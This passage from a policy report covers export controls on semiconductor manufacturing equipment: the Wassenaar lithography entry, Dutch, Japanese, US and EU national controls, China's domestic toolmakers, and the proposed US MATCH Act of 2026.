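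| Type of machine | Main Chinese makers | Position by the end of 2025 | Strength of the foreign availability argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | In regular use at Chinese chipmakers | Strong for many tools, weaker for the most advanced |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | In regular use, with gaps in the most precise processes | Fairly strong for ordinary tools |
| DUV lithography | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | Older dry machines available, an immersion machine in trials | Weak |
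| EUV lithography | State-backed project in Shenzhen | Prototype without a working chip | None yet |

Chinese firms supplied about 35 per cent of the chip equipment used in China in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, according to estimates relayed by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce in January 2026. Their share was above 40 per cent in etching and deposition. Such estimates depend heavily on whether analysts count machines or money, since domestic tools tend to be cheaper. AMEC's sales rose by about 45 per cent in 2024 to roughly 9 billion yuan, which was still less than a tenth of the sales of Lam Research, the American market leader.

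Government policy is pushing the share up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The rule was not public, and officials relaxed it for advanced production lines where Chinese tools were not ready. A toolmaker with guaranteed customers can improve its machines through use, which is hard when every factory prefers an American or Japanese product.

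Lithography remains the main exception. ASML, Nikon and Canon make nearly all the lithography machines that the world's chip factories buy. In September 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a domestic DUV machine with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an alignment error of up to 8 nanometres between layers. That error is too large for making advanced chips with DUV light, which requires repeated, closely aligned exposures.

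A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was trying out an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. A successful trial would matter a great deal because China uses immersion machines in place of EUV. But chipmakers usually need years to get a trial machine running reliably day and night, and a few trial machines would not meet the test's requirement of sufficient supply.

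In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, built by a team that included former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. On that timetable, Chinese supply will not seriously challenge Wassenaar's control on EUV machines for some years.

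The supply argument therefore applies mostly to items that members have not yet listed. If the Netherlands or Japan proposed a new entry for ordinary deposition tools, another member could reasonably ask what the control would achieve when Naura sells similar ones. The proposer could answer that Chinese tools still rely on some foreign parts, or that they work less well at the smallest dimensions. Members would then have to define the item by performance and raise the threshold as Chinese firms caught up.

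China's own export restrictions could weaken the argument a little. The test matters most where a supplier outside the regime sells freely, and China has begun to restrict some advanced chip technology in the draft catalogue. If it also restricted lithography or etching tools, buyers in third countries could no longer count on getting them from China. But this would not affect buyers inside China, whom the present controls on chip equipment are meant to stop.

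### Borrowing the list while criticising the regime

China's extensive use of Wassenaar's work is the best evidence that it does not want the arrangement to collapse. In its 2022 submission, the foreign ministry wrote that the regimes "play important roles" in non-proliferation and that many countries, "including China", draw on their control lists. China's unified dual-use list also sorts entries in much the same way as the EU's.

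This extends the reach of Wassenaar's standards and makes it harder for Beijing to tell developing countries that the lists themselves are illegitimate. China's 2024 working paper accordingly accepted that states may control dual-use goods "as necessary" and objected only to undue restrictions.

China borrows selectively, however. The regimes' lists cover some critical minerals only above a stated purity or in a particular form, while China controls many of them far more broadly. It has also taken as much from American export controls as from Wassenaar. Its control list and its list of "unreliable entities" target foreign companies much as American blacklists do, and its watch list for buyers that fail to cooperate with checks is modelled on an American one. A country that copied the Chinese system would therefore adopt Wassenaar's technical descriptions along with a way to use them for retaliation.

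China's intent is easiest to see in its UN campaign, because the 2022 submission names the four regimes and proposes a possible alternative to them. But even there, China seems more interested in stopping the United States from using the regimes against it than in ending them. Developing countries had long complained about the regimes, but China brought its own resolution on the issue to the General Assembly only in 2021, after the United States had begun cutting Huawei off from advanced chips. China also softened its demands on the regimes as it gained votes.

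American tariffs and chip controls, arms sales to Taiwan and a Japanese prime minister's remarks would probably have provoked China's retaliation even if the Wassenaar Arrangement had never existed. China would probably also have developed its own chip equipment without the Arrangement. Beijing wanted a domestic industry long before the current restrictions, but the restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers a pressing reason to buy from it. Douglas Fuller, in Qiao-Franco and colleagues' report, says the American controls may ironically produce a more capable Chinese technology sector by forcing Huawei and others to develop local suppliers.

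These side effects could still do more damage than the UN campaign. A capable Chinese toolmaker makes a control less useful, whatever its owners think of Wassenaar. When the two largest economies treat export controls as bargaining chips, other governments have less reason to believe that a new entry on the control list is about weapons. SIPRI's Maletta and Su observe that cooperation on non-proliferation is already becoming a lower priority as a result. China shares responsibility for this with the United States, which helped found the arrangement.

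## How allies restrict chipmaking machines without Wassenaar agreement

The Wassenaar control list covers only a small part of the chip equipment that the United States and its allies now keep from China. They have restricted the rest under their own laws, over which Russia has no vote. The gap is easiest to measure for lithography machines, because a short formula determines which ones need a licence.

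### Which lithography machines the common list covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) deals with these machines in item 3.B.1.f. A machine that projects patterns onto wafers needs a licence if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. It also needs one if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to this formula:

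minimum feature size = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. A wider cone prints finer detail. In air the aperture can't exceed 1, but water between the lens and the wafer has let toolmakers reach 1.35. The factor of 0.35 stands for everything else that affects resolution, such as the light-sensitive coating and the way the machine shapes its beam.

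| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size with 0.35 | Feature size with 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| DUV dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |

An EUV machine needs a licence simply because its wavelength is shorter than 193 nanometres. The entry also covers machines with a calculated feature size of 45 nanometres or less. A DUV immersion machine meets neither test, because its wavelength is exactly 193 nanometres and its calculated feature size is 50. Reaching 45 would require a numerical aperture of 1.50. No water-immersion machine, however good, can achieve that, because water's refractive index at this wavelength is about 1.44, so the entry excludes them all.

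The formula also understates what these machines can do. Factories use them to print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure, and finer lines with several exposures. Using a factor of 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure, would put the machines' calculated resolution below the threshold.

The threshold seems unchanged since 2022. When the EU copied the December 2024 Wassenaar list into its own law, it added only a cross-reference to this entry, according to the official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The chair's account of the 2025 plenary did not mention lithography.

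The common list covers even less of the equipment for other chipmaking steps. It includes some machines that implant ions or grow crystal layers, equipment for making masks, and the blank plates for EUV masks. But members dropped plasma deposition equipment from the list in 2011 and dry etching equipment in 2015.

### The EUV machine that never reached China

The Wassenaar Arrangement does not decide who may buy even a listed machine. In April 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML, according to a Nikkei report cited in Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*, though ASML never named the customer. The Dutch government licensed the sale of the $150 million machine that year, according to ITPro's *Report claims US pressured Dutch government to scrap China trade deal*, and broke no Wassenaar rule by doing so.

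The United States then tried to persuade the Netherlands to stop the sale, and officials from the two countries held at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Washington also looked for a way to block the sale under its own law. At the time, it claimed authority over foreign goods bound for China if controlled American content made up at least 25 per cent of their value, but the machine reportedly fell below that threshold.

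ASML's licence expired unused at the end of June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. China has not received an EUV machine from ASML since. Silicon UK gives the year of expiry as 2018, but that must be a mistake, because the American lobbying it describes took place in 2019.

Fortune (2024) instead reports that American rules imposed in 2019 stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. The account based on the Dutch licence is more convincing, because the US government would hardly have needed to send its secretary of state to argue against the sale if it could have forbidden it.

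The listing still mattered because it meant ASML had to ask for a licence. The Dutch government could stop the sale by not acting on the application, without passing a new law or naming China. It could not do the same for DUV immersion machines until it introduced a licence requirement for them.

### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China under the Export Control Reform Act, a 2018 law that lets it control goods without the agreement of any export control regime. It added certain deposition tools, defined by their technical features, to its control list. It also required a licence for almost any American item, listed or not, that an exporter knew would go to an advanced chip factory in China.

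The department defined an advanced factory by what it made:

- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors, or of the 16 or 14 nanometre generations and below
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, half the distance between repeating lines, of 18 nanometres or less
- flash memory with 128 or more layers

The rules also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping such a factory develop or make chips, even if the equipment was foreign. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese customers within days.

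Dutch and Japanese companies, however, could still sell most of their own machines. A Chinese factory that could no longer buy an etching tool from Lam Research might get one from Tokyo Electron, and the American rules did not cover immersion lithography machines with little American content. American toolmakers could lose sales without China losing its chipmaking capability, so Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls.

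In October 2023 the department revised its equipment rules to make them more effective and address continuing security concerns, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023). The revision moved more of the controls into detailed descriptions of particular machines, which allies could copy more easily than a rule about American citizens.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They published no text, and each government then wrote its own rules.

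The Dutch government announced its regulation on 30 June 2023, to take effect on 1 September. Exporters apply to Dutch customs for authorisation, and the trade minister is responsible for the decision, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). The requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, so the regulation does not need to name China. Its legal basis is Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Besides immersion lithography, the Dutch regulation covered some deposition equipment and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks.

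The Dutch used overlay to separate the best immersion lithography machines from older ones. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer. If the second of several exposures lands slightly too far to one side, the gaps between lines become uneven and the chip may fail. The 2023 rules covered machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.

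Licences already issued let ASML keep shipping these machines until January 2024. Some weeks before then, American officials asked the company to cancel certain deliveries, and it did, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The number of cancelled orders is not public. Dutch law still allowed these deliveries nearly a year after the understanding, so Washington again relied on persuasion to stop them.

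Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023, under an ordinance based on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. They added 23 types of equipment, covering a broader range than the Dutch list because Japanese firms make tools for nearly every step. Eleven were for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Like the Dutch, Japan did not name a target country. Exporters could use simplified licences for 42 countries and regions, but they had to apply for a licence for each sale to China.

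| Measure | Took effect | Chip equipment covered | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules | October 2022, later widened | Listed tools, almost any American item for advanced Chinese factories, help from Americans | Export Control Reform Act |
| Japanese list | July 2023 | 23 types of tool | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| First Dutch list | September 2023 | Newer immersion machines, some deposition tools, EUV pellicles | Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation |
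| Dutch extension | September 2024 | Older immersion machines | Article 9 |
| Second Dutch extension | April 2025 | Some measuring and inspection tools | Article 9 |
| EU list | November 2025 | Lithography, etching, deposition, EUV masks and pellicles | Article 17(1) of the same regulation |

### How a licensing decision moved from Washington to The Hague

The Dutch extension of September 2024 looks like a further tightening, but it mainly changed which government issued the licences.

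In its October 2023 revision, the Commerce Department claimed authority over somewhat older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, even if they contained only a trace of controlled American content. ASML therefore needed Washington's permission to ship its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i models to such factories, even from the Netherlands. The department exempted machines from any country that required its own licence for them.

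On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published a new entry in its official gazette, the Staatscourant (2024). The entry covered machines with an overlay error above 1.50 nanometres and up to 2.40, and used a factor of 0.25 in the formula for feature size. With that factor, the formula gives immersion machines a feature size below 45 nanometres and dry machines one above it. Overlay error then distinguishes between generations of immersion machine.

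Because the American exception now applied, ASML (2024) announced that it would seek licenses for these two models from the Dutch government instead of the American one, citing the relevant paragraph of the US regulations. According to an AFP report carried by Space War (2024), ASML described the change as a way to "harmonize the approach" to licensing and expected it to have no effect on its finances.

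Dutch trade minister Reinette Klever said she had acted for security reasons, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). That may be true, but the new entry also returned to the Dutch government a decision that the US government had taken over. ASML's forecast suggests the company did not expect the Dutch to refuse many more sales than the Americans had.

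The Netherlands extended its controls again, adding measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2025), this extension affected only a very limited number of technologies.

Washington offered a similar bargain in December 2024, on a larger scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip equipment made abroad with American technology. The extension exempted exports from countries whose controls Washington considered comparable, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

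### "Wassenaar minus one"

The deal on chip equipment began with three countries. During 2024 a wider group used the same method for technologies that Russia was blocking in Vienna. Under this approach, which specialists call "Wassenaar minus one", members other than Russia put a shared text into their national laws without waiting for it to be added to the common list. The group has no charter, secretariat or fixed membership.

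Spain began adding items to its national control list in 2023. France and the United Kingdom followed in the spring of 2024, and Germany, Italy and Canada did so that summer. Japan also extended its list in 2024. The lists differed, but they drew on the same set of items, including quantum computers, the refrigerators that cool them, electron microscopes for examining chips, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors.

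*Technical Proposals*, an undated annex on the Latvian government's legislation portal, gives an idea of how the countries worked. It uses Wassenaar's numbering and definitions, and presents its items as "a complement" to the existing controls, "in no case" removing any of them. For lithography, it adopts the 0.25 factor and an overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres.

The deposition entries are far more complicated than the one for lithography. One covers machines that deposit tungsten in channels less than 40 nanometres wide. Another covers machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with certain insulators without leaving voids. Others specify sequences of chemical treatments, with a temperature range for each. Most depend on what a machine was "designed for", which leaves room for dispute, because a factory can often adapt a tool to a new process. They also name specific materials, such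 as cobalt and ruthenium, so an entry could become obsolete if factories change how they wire their chips.

The United States gave other governments a reason to adopt similar controls. On 6 September 2024, the day of the Dutch announcement, it placed licence requirements on many of these items for exports to nearly all countries. It also created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that let companies ship an item without a licence to any country that had adopted an equivalent control on it. Japan, Italy and the United Kingdom were among the first to qualify.

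The exception applies item by item, so a government benefits from each control it copies. Its companies get American quantum parts or chip tools with less paperwork, and the United States gets another country that will check sales to China. Unlike the Wassenaar list, however, this arrangement depends on Washington alone, which decides what counts as equivalent and can change the list of eligible countries.

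### How the EU added items without consensus

National control lists suit the EU poorly because goods move freely between member states. The Dutch regulation doesn't require a licence to send a machine to another member state, and that state might not control the machine's onward export. Article 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state require licences for items on another's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the European Commission published an updated collection of these lists in July 2026 for that purpose.

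The Commission wanted the same public controls in all 27 EU countries, as it had argued in a white paper in January 2024. But it can add items to the common EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes. If those commitments included only decisions the regimes had adopted, Russia could use its veto in Wassenaar to keep items off the EU list too.

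The European Commission got around this by relying on the wording of Article 17(1) of the regulation. It reasoned that the article requires commitments that member states have accepted, whether or not the arrangement has listed the items. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

This reading fits the wording of the article but goes beyond its purpose. When EU governments make a promise to one another, they are not obviously making it as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia. Cyprus is in the EU but not in the Arrangement, so it could not have accepted anything as a Wassenaar member. An exporter who lost a large sale might one day challenge the reading in court. It was easier to defend politically, since every EU member state had agreed.

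The new list took effect on 15 November 2025. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* records new entries for lithography, dry etching, deposition, EUV masks and pellicles, scanning electron microscopes, and equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures. Etching tools returned to the EU list ten years after Wassenaar members dropped them from theirs. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission used the same method for the 2026 update.

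If the final lithography entry kept the 1.50 nanometre limit in *Technical Proposals*, the EU list covers ASML's newer immersion machines but not the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Only the Dutch regulation would still control those two models. This gap makes little practical difference while ASML ships from the Netherlands, but a later Dutch government could drop the control without asking the rest of the EU.

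### Where the national controls differ

American controls depend largely on the buyer, while Dutch and Japanese controls depend mainly on what the machine can do. An American company may need a licence to sell even an ordinary tool to an advanced Chinese factory, but a Japanese competitor can usually sell the same factory a comparable tool if the tool's specifications fall outside Japan's list. In October 2025 the US House committee on China reported that such differences had let non-American toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply.

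Parts are another gap. Chinese toolmakers need valves, pumps, lenses and power supplies, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. The Wassenaar entry covers components specially designed for listed machines, so it applies to parts made for an EUV machine but not those made only for an immersion machine. The United States restricts many parts bound for Chinese toolmakers, but its allies have been slower to do so.

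Some suppliers are in countries outside the group. Israeli firms make measuring equipment for chip factories, and companies in Singapore and Malaysia build modules for larger machines. Governments that base their control lists on Wassenaar's automatically adopt its new entries, but not new Dutch or Japanese ones. The December 2024 American rule was partly an attempt to restrict these exports, which it could do only by claiming authority over goods made in other countries.

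Allies with matching control lists can also make different licensing decisions. Wassenaar members report licence refusals to each other only for items on the common list, so if the Netherlands refuses to license an immersion machine, no Wassenaar rule requires it to tell Japan, where Nikon makes competing machines. Allies can share this information privately, but outsiders cannot check how often they do.

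### Servicing machines already in China

A ban on new sales affects only future capacity, because China keeps the machines it already has. Lithography machines need regular adjustment, software updates and replacement parts to stay precise, and the maker's own engineers often provide these. Withholding that help could reduce the output of Chinese factories within months.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's entry on chip technology covers knowledge for developing or producing listed equipment, but not for repairing it. Its software entry covers programs specially designed for using listed lithography machines, but immersion machines aren't listed. The Dutch regulation partly fills these gaps by controlling specially designed software for the equipment it covers.

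In the spring of 2024, the Biden administration urged the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune (2025). The two governments later reached what Fortune calls a handshake agreement to limit maintenance. Two senior Biden officials said the Dutch backed away from it after Donald Trump won the election that November.

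Dutch reluctance to cut off service is understandable. ASML has contracts with these customers, and China could retaliate. A cutoff would push Chinese engineers to learn to maintain the machines themselves, which would help them build their own. But an informal agreement that lapses after an election is a weak basis for a control, and this one left American engineers barred from work that Dutch engineers could still do.

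### What China still buys

China's purchases of foreign chip equipment rose sharply while these controls were coming into force. ASML's sales there grew from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, when China accounted for more than a third of its revenue. The House committee calculated that the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022.

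Those figures don't prove that the controls failed. Much of the equipment was for making older kinds of chip, which the allies had chosen not to restrict. Chinese firms were also stockpiling in case the rules tightened, and ASML could fill old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from about 41 per cent in 2024 to about a third in 2025, and the company expected about a fifth of its sales in 2026 to come from China.

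The controls came too late to stop China from making fairly advanced chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV, using immersion machines and repeated exposures. By then SMIC already had many of the machines it needed. The EUV restriction has been more effective because it began before China had received any EUV machines.

Sales of DUV machines are still the main point of dispute. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, told the US secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). These shipments would not necessarily break any rule, because many dry machines need no licence and the Dutch government can license the immersion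 machines it controls.

Responding to an American bill that could restrict ASML further, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November 2026 that the bloc's export controls were "effective" and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). There is no public evidence that ASML has shipped controlled machines to China without the required licences. But Moolenaar objects to sales that European law allows, which even perfect enforcement of the present rules would not stop.

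## American pressure on allies and proposals for a replacement regime

The United States wants its allies to sell China less chip equipment than their own laws now allow, and the Wassenaar Arrangement has no way to settle the disagreement. Congress is close to passing a law that would apply US controls to allied companies if their governments do not adopt matching ones. Several former officials instead propose a smaller export control group whose members already agree on more.

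### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act was introduced in Congress in April 2026 as H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate. The introduced text and the two revisions that followed by June all use American controls as the standard for allies, and none of them mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The introduced text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out a timetable. Within 60 days of the law's enactment, the Commerce and State departments would list the machines and the Chinese factories they want to restrict. Meanwhile they would press every allied country that makes such machines to do two things:

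- refuse sales of the listed machines to anywhere in China
- refuse to sell anything under US jurisdiction to the listed factories, or to service such equipment there

After 150 days the departments would have to certify to Congress that all the allied supplier countries had complied, or name those that had not. Washington would then impose its own controls on exports from the named countries. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to adopt the controls.

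The bill defines an allied supplier as any country that makes the listed equipment and is not a "country of concern". Allied suppliers could include South Korea, Israel and Singapore as well as the Netherlands and Japan. The countries of concern include Russia, which is a Wassenaar member.

The bill as introduced covers all DUV immersion lithography machines, regardless of their accuracy, and certain etching and deposition tools. It also covers other machines if no country of concern makes comparable ones in high volume. This test resembles Wassenaar's foreign availability test but is much harder for a Chinese product to pass, because the bill compares it with the global market leader's product.

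The bill as introduced lists fifteen Chinese companies, including the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, as well as Huawei and toolmakers such as AMEC, Naura and SMEE. It exempts foreign-owned factories in China that existed before the law, which would protect the memory chip plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

### How far American jurisdiction would reach

In 2024, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chip equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Under the proposed MATCH Act, an ally could lose that exemption.

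Under the bill, American authority could extend to a foreign product in any of three cases:

- American technology or software, or a factory that depends on them, produced it.
- It contains any controlled American content at all.
- It contains a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment.

The rule on content would remove the obstacle that Washington met in 2019, when ASML's EUV machine for China reportedly contained too little American content for US law to apply. The rule on chips would reach further, because any modern lithography machine contains chips in its motors, sensors and computers, and American software and tools are so common in the chip industry that almost every chip would count. A toolmaker could therefore still need an American licence after removing every American part from its machine.

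The bill also lets Washington restrict what foreign toolmakers do with essential parts that are already under US jurisdiction. In California, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV machines, so the Commerce Department could forbid ASML from using them in machines bound for China. This would be easier to enforce than a claim of jurisdiction over a finished machine in the Netherlands, because the part has to leave the United States first.

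### How the bill changed between April and June

In April, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a revised version of H.R. 8170 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he proposed adding a third version to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

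| | Introduced text | Committee text, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications for sales | Refuse | Normally refuse | Normally refuse |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, refuse | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Minimum list of tools | All immersion machines, some etching and deposition tools, anything already needing a US licence for China | US entries for chipmaking and testing tools, plus tools and parts that the US or an ally already normally refuses | US entries for chipmaking and testing tools |
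| Firms covered whatever chips they make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, all Chinese toolmakers, their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under US restrictions, all Chinese toolmakers | Same as April |
| Allies' part in choosing targets | None stated | None stated | Consultation |

Allies gained some flexibility and more time, as the deadline moved from 150 to 240 days. The extension matters because, after the understanding of late January 2023, Japan needed about 175 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about 215. Both would have missed the first deadline and met the second, even though they had already agreed in principle at the start of that period.

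The revisions narrowed the list of factories more than the list of machines. Hua Hong's plants for older chips would no longer be covered automatically, but any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips still would be. The later texts no longer name immersion machines, but they use an American control list entry for lithography and drop one of its conditions, apparently the limit on overlay accuracy. If that is the condition dropped, the texts still cover every immersion machine, including the older models that the Dutch government can now license.

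Another change helps China slightly. The bill as introduced would have judged Chinese competition as it stood when the law took effect. The later versions drop that date and require a new review every year for five years, so a tool could come off the list once Chinese firms made a good equivalent in volume. Tools on the minimum list would stay on it even then.

The June amendment also let officials send their certifications to Congress confidentially. This would suit an ally that fears Chinese retaliation, because it could tighten its controls without the United States saying publicly that it had done so under pressure.

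### Where the bill stands

As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passing but not yet law. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

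Days later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the bill too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But negotiators included it, along with two bills on AI chips, in the defence bill they released late on 8 December. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the package the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which relays reports from the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

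The defence bill has been harder to pass than usual this year. The House passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Negotiators may have changed the deadlines or the tool list since June. Techkoll does not give either, but it reports that the final text presses allies to stop servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories.

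### The objections from The Hague, Brussels and ASML

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when ministers made their second trip to Washington in a short period to discuss it (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November it formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington again on 9 and 10 December, as the bill moved towards a vote.

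In the worst case, the bill could make ASML lose all its business in China except sales to the exempt foreign-owned factories. The minimum list seems to leave out ASML's dry DUV machines, which print coarser detail, but the general test would probably cover them if American officials chose to apply it, since no Chinese firm makes comparable machines in high volume.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue, so the estimate seems to assume that ASML would lose nearly all its Chinese business. The loss would be smaller if Washington did not restrict dry machines, or if customers elsewhere bought the machines that China could not.

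Dutch finance minister Eelco Heinen has also disputed the security case, saying that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Finance Minister Heinen on MATCH Act*, 2026). This is the weakest of the Dutch arguments. Although immersion machines have not brought China level with the leading chipmakers, they let SMIC make a 7 nanometre processor for Huawei in 2023, and the Netherlands itself controls their export on security grounds.

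The European Commission objects on procedural grounds. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another, IO+ reported. ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act on 9 December. It fears a chain of effects across the whole chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*). China had denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

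### The case for compulsion

The bill's sponsors argue in its opening findings that gaps between national controls let China get around the strictest ones, and that the United States should work with allies to close those gaps and "ensure a level global playing field". On this view, consultation has already been tried and has fallen short. Washington had to lobby for months to stop the export of one EUV machine in 2019, and a handshake agreement on servicing collapsed after the 2024 election.

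The text also plainly reflects commercial interests. The committee version forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. It also states that the law does not direct officials to adopt American controls that allies do not match in practice. American toolmakers have lost Chinese sales to Japanese and Dutch competitors since 2022, and a common ban would end that disadvantage. This commercial interest does not make the security argument wrong, but it helps explain why Dutch ministers doubt that security is the only aim.

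Pressure of this kind worked in 2024, when the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for two older ASML models, which qualified it for an American exemption. The MATCH Act would offer allies a similar exchange on a much larger scale and with a deadline. If an ally adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own controls on exports from that country. If the ally later weakened them, the United States would have to reimpose its controls within 60 days of determining that it had done so. Under later versions of the bill, lenient licensing counts as weakening.

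Dutch officials can still approve sales of those two models, but to keep the exemption under the MATCH Act, they would have to refuse nearly all applications. The Dutch government would be issuing licences under a policy set by Congress, so it is hard to call this alignment by consent.

The bill also calls for a kind of control that allies have mostly avoided. Dutch and Japanese rules restrict machines based on what they can do, whereas the bill calls on allies to block almost everything bound for particular factories. A government could add a machine to its control list within the deadline, but it might need legislation to gain the power to restrict unlisted goods by customer. In the EU, such a power would also affect a trade policy that member states share.

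One ally's refusal could also affect the others. American officials must certify that all allied suppliers have complied. If one has not, the texts require a US licence to service any item under American jurisdiction at the listed factories, and they do not limit this requirement to engineers from the country that refused. A Japanese company could therefore need a US licence because the Netherlands refused.

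Compulsion is most likely to succeed in the short term, because ASML depends on its American customers and cannot quickly replace its American parts. Over time, it gives every foreign toolmaker a reason to reduce its exposure to US law. It also supports China's complaint that Washington imposes its own policies on other countries, a complaint some allied ministers now make in similar terms.

### Why some former officials want a new regime

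The alternative to pressing allies is to have a different group of countries make the rules. In "COCOM's Daughter?", a 2022 article in the trade journal WorldECR, Kevin Wolf and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new regime of technologically advanced democracies alongside the four existing export control regimes. Wolf ran export control policy at the US Commerce Department under President Barack Obama.

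Wolf mainly argues that governments built the present regimes to keep particular goods out of weapons programmes, not to counter a rival state's strategic aims. Wassenaar's military test for new control-list entries and its commitment not to target any state both fit that narrower purpose.

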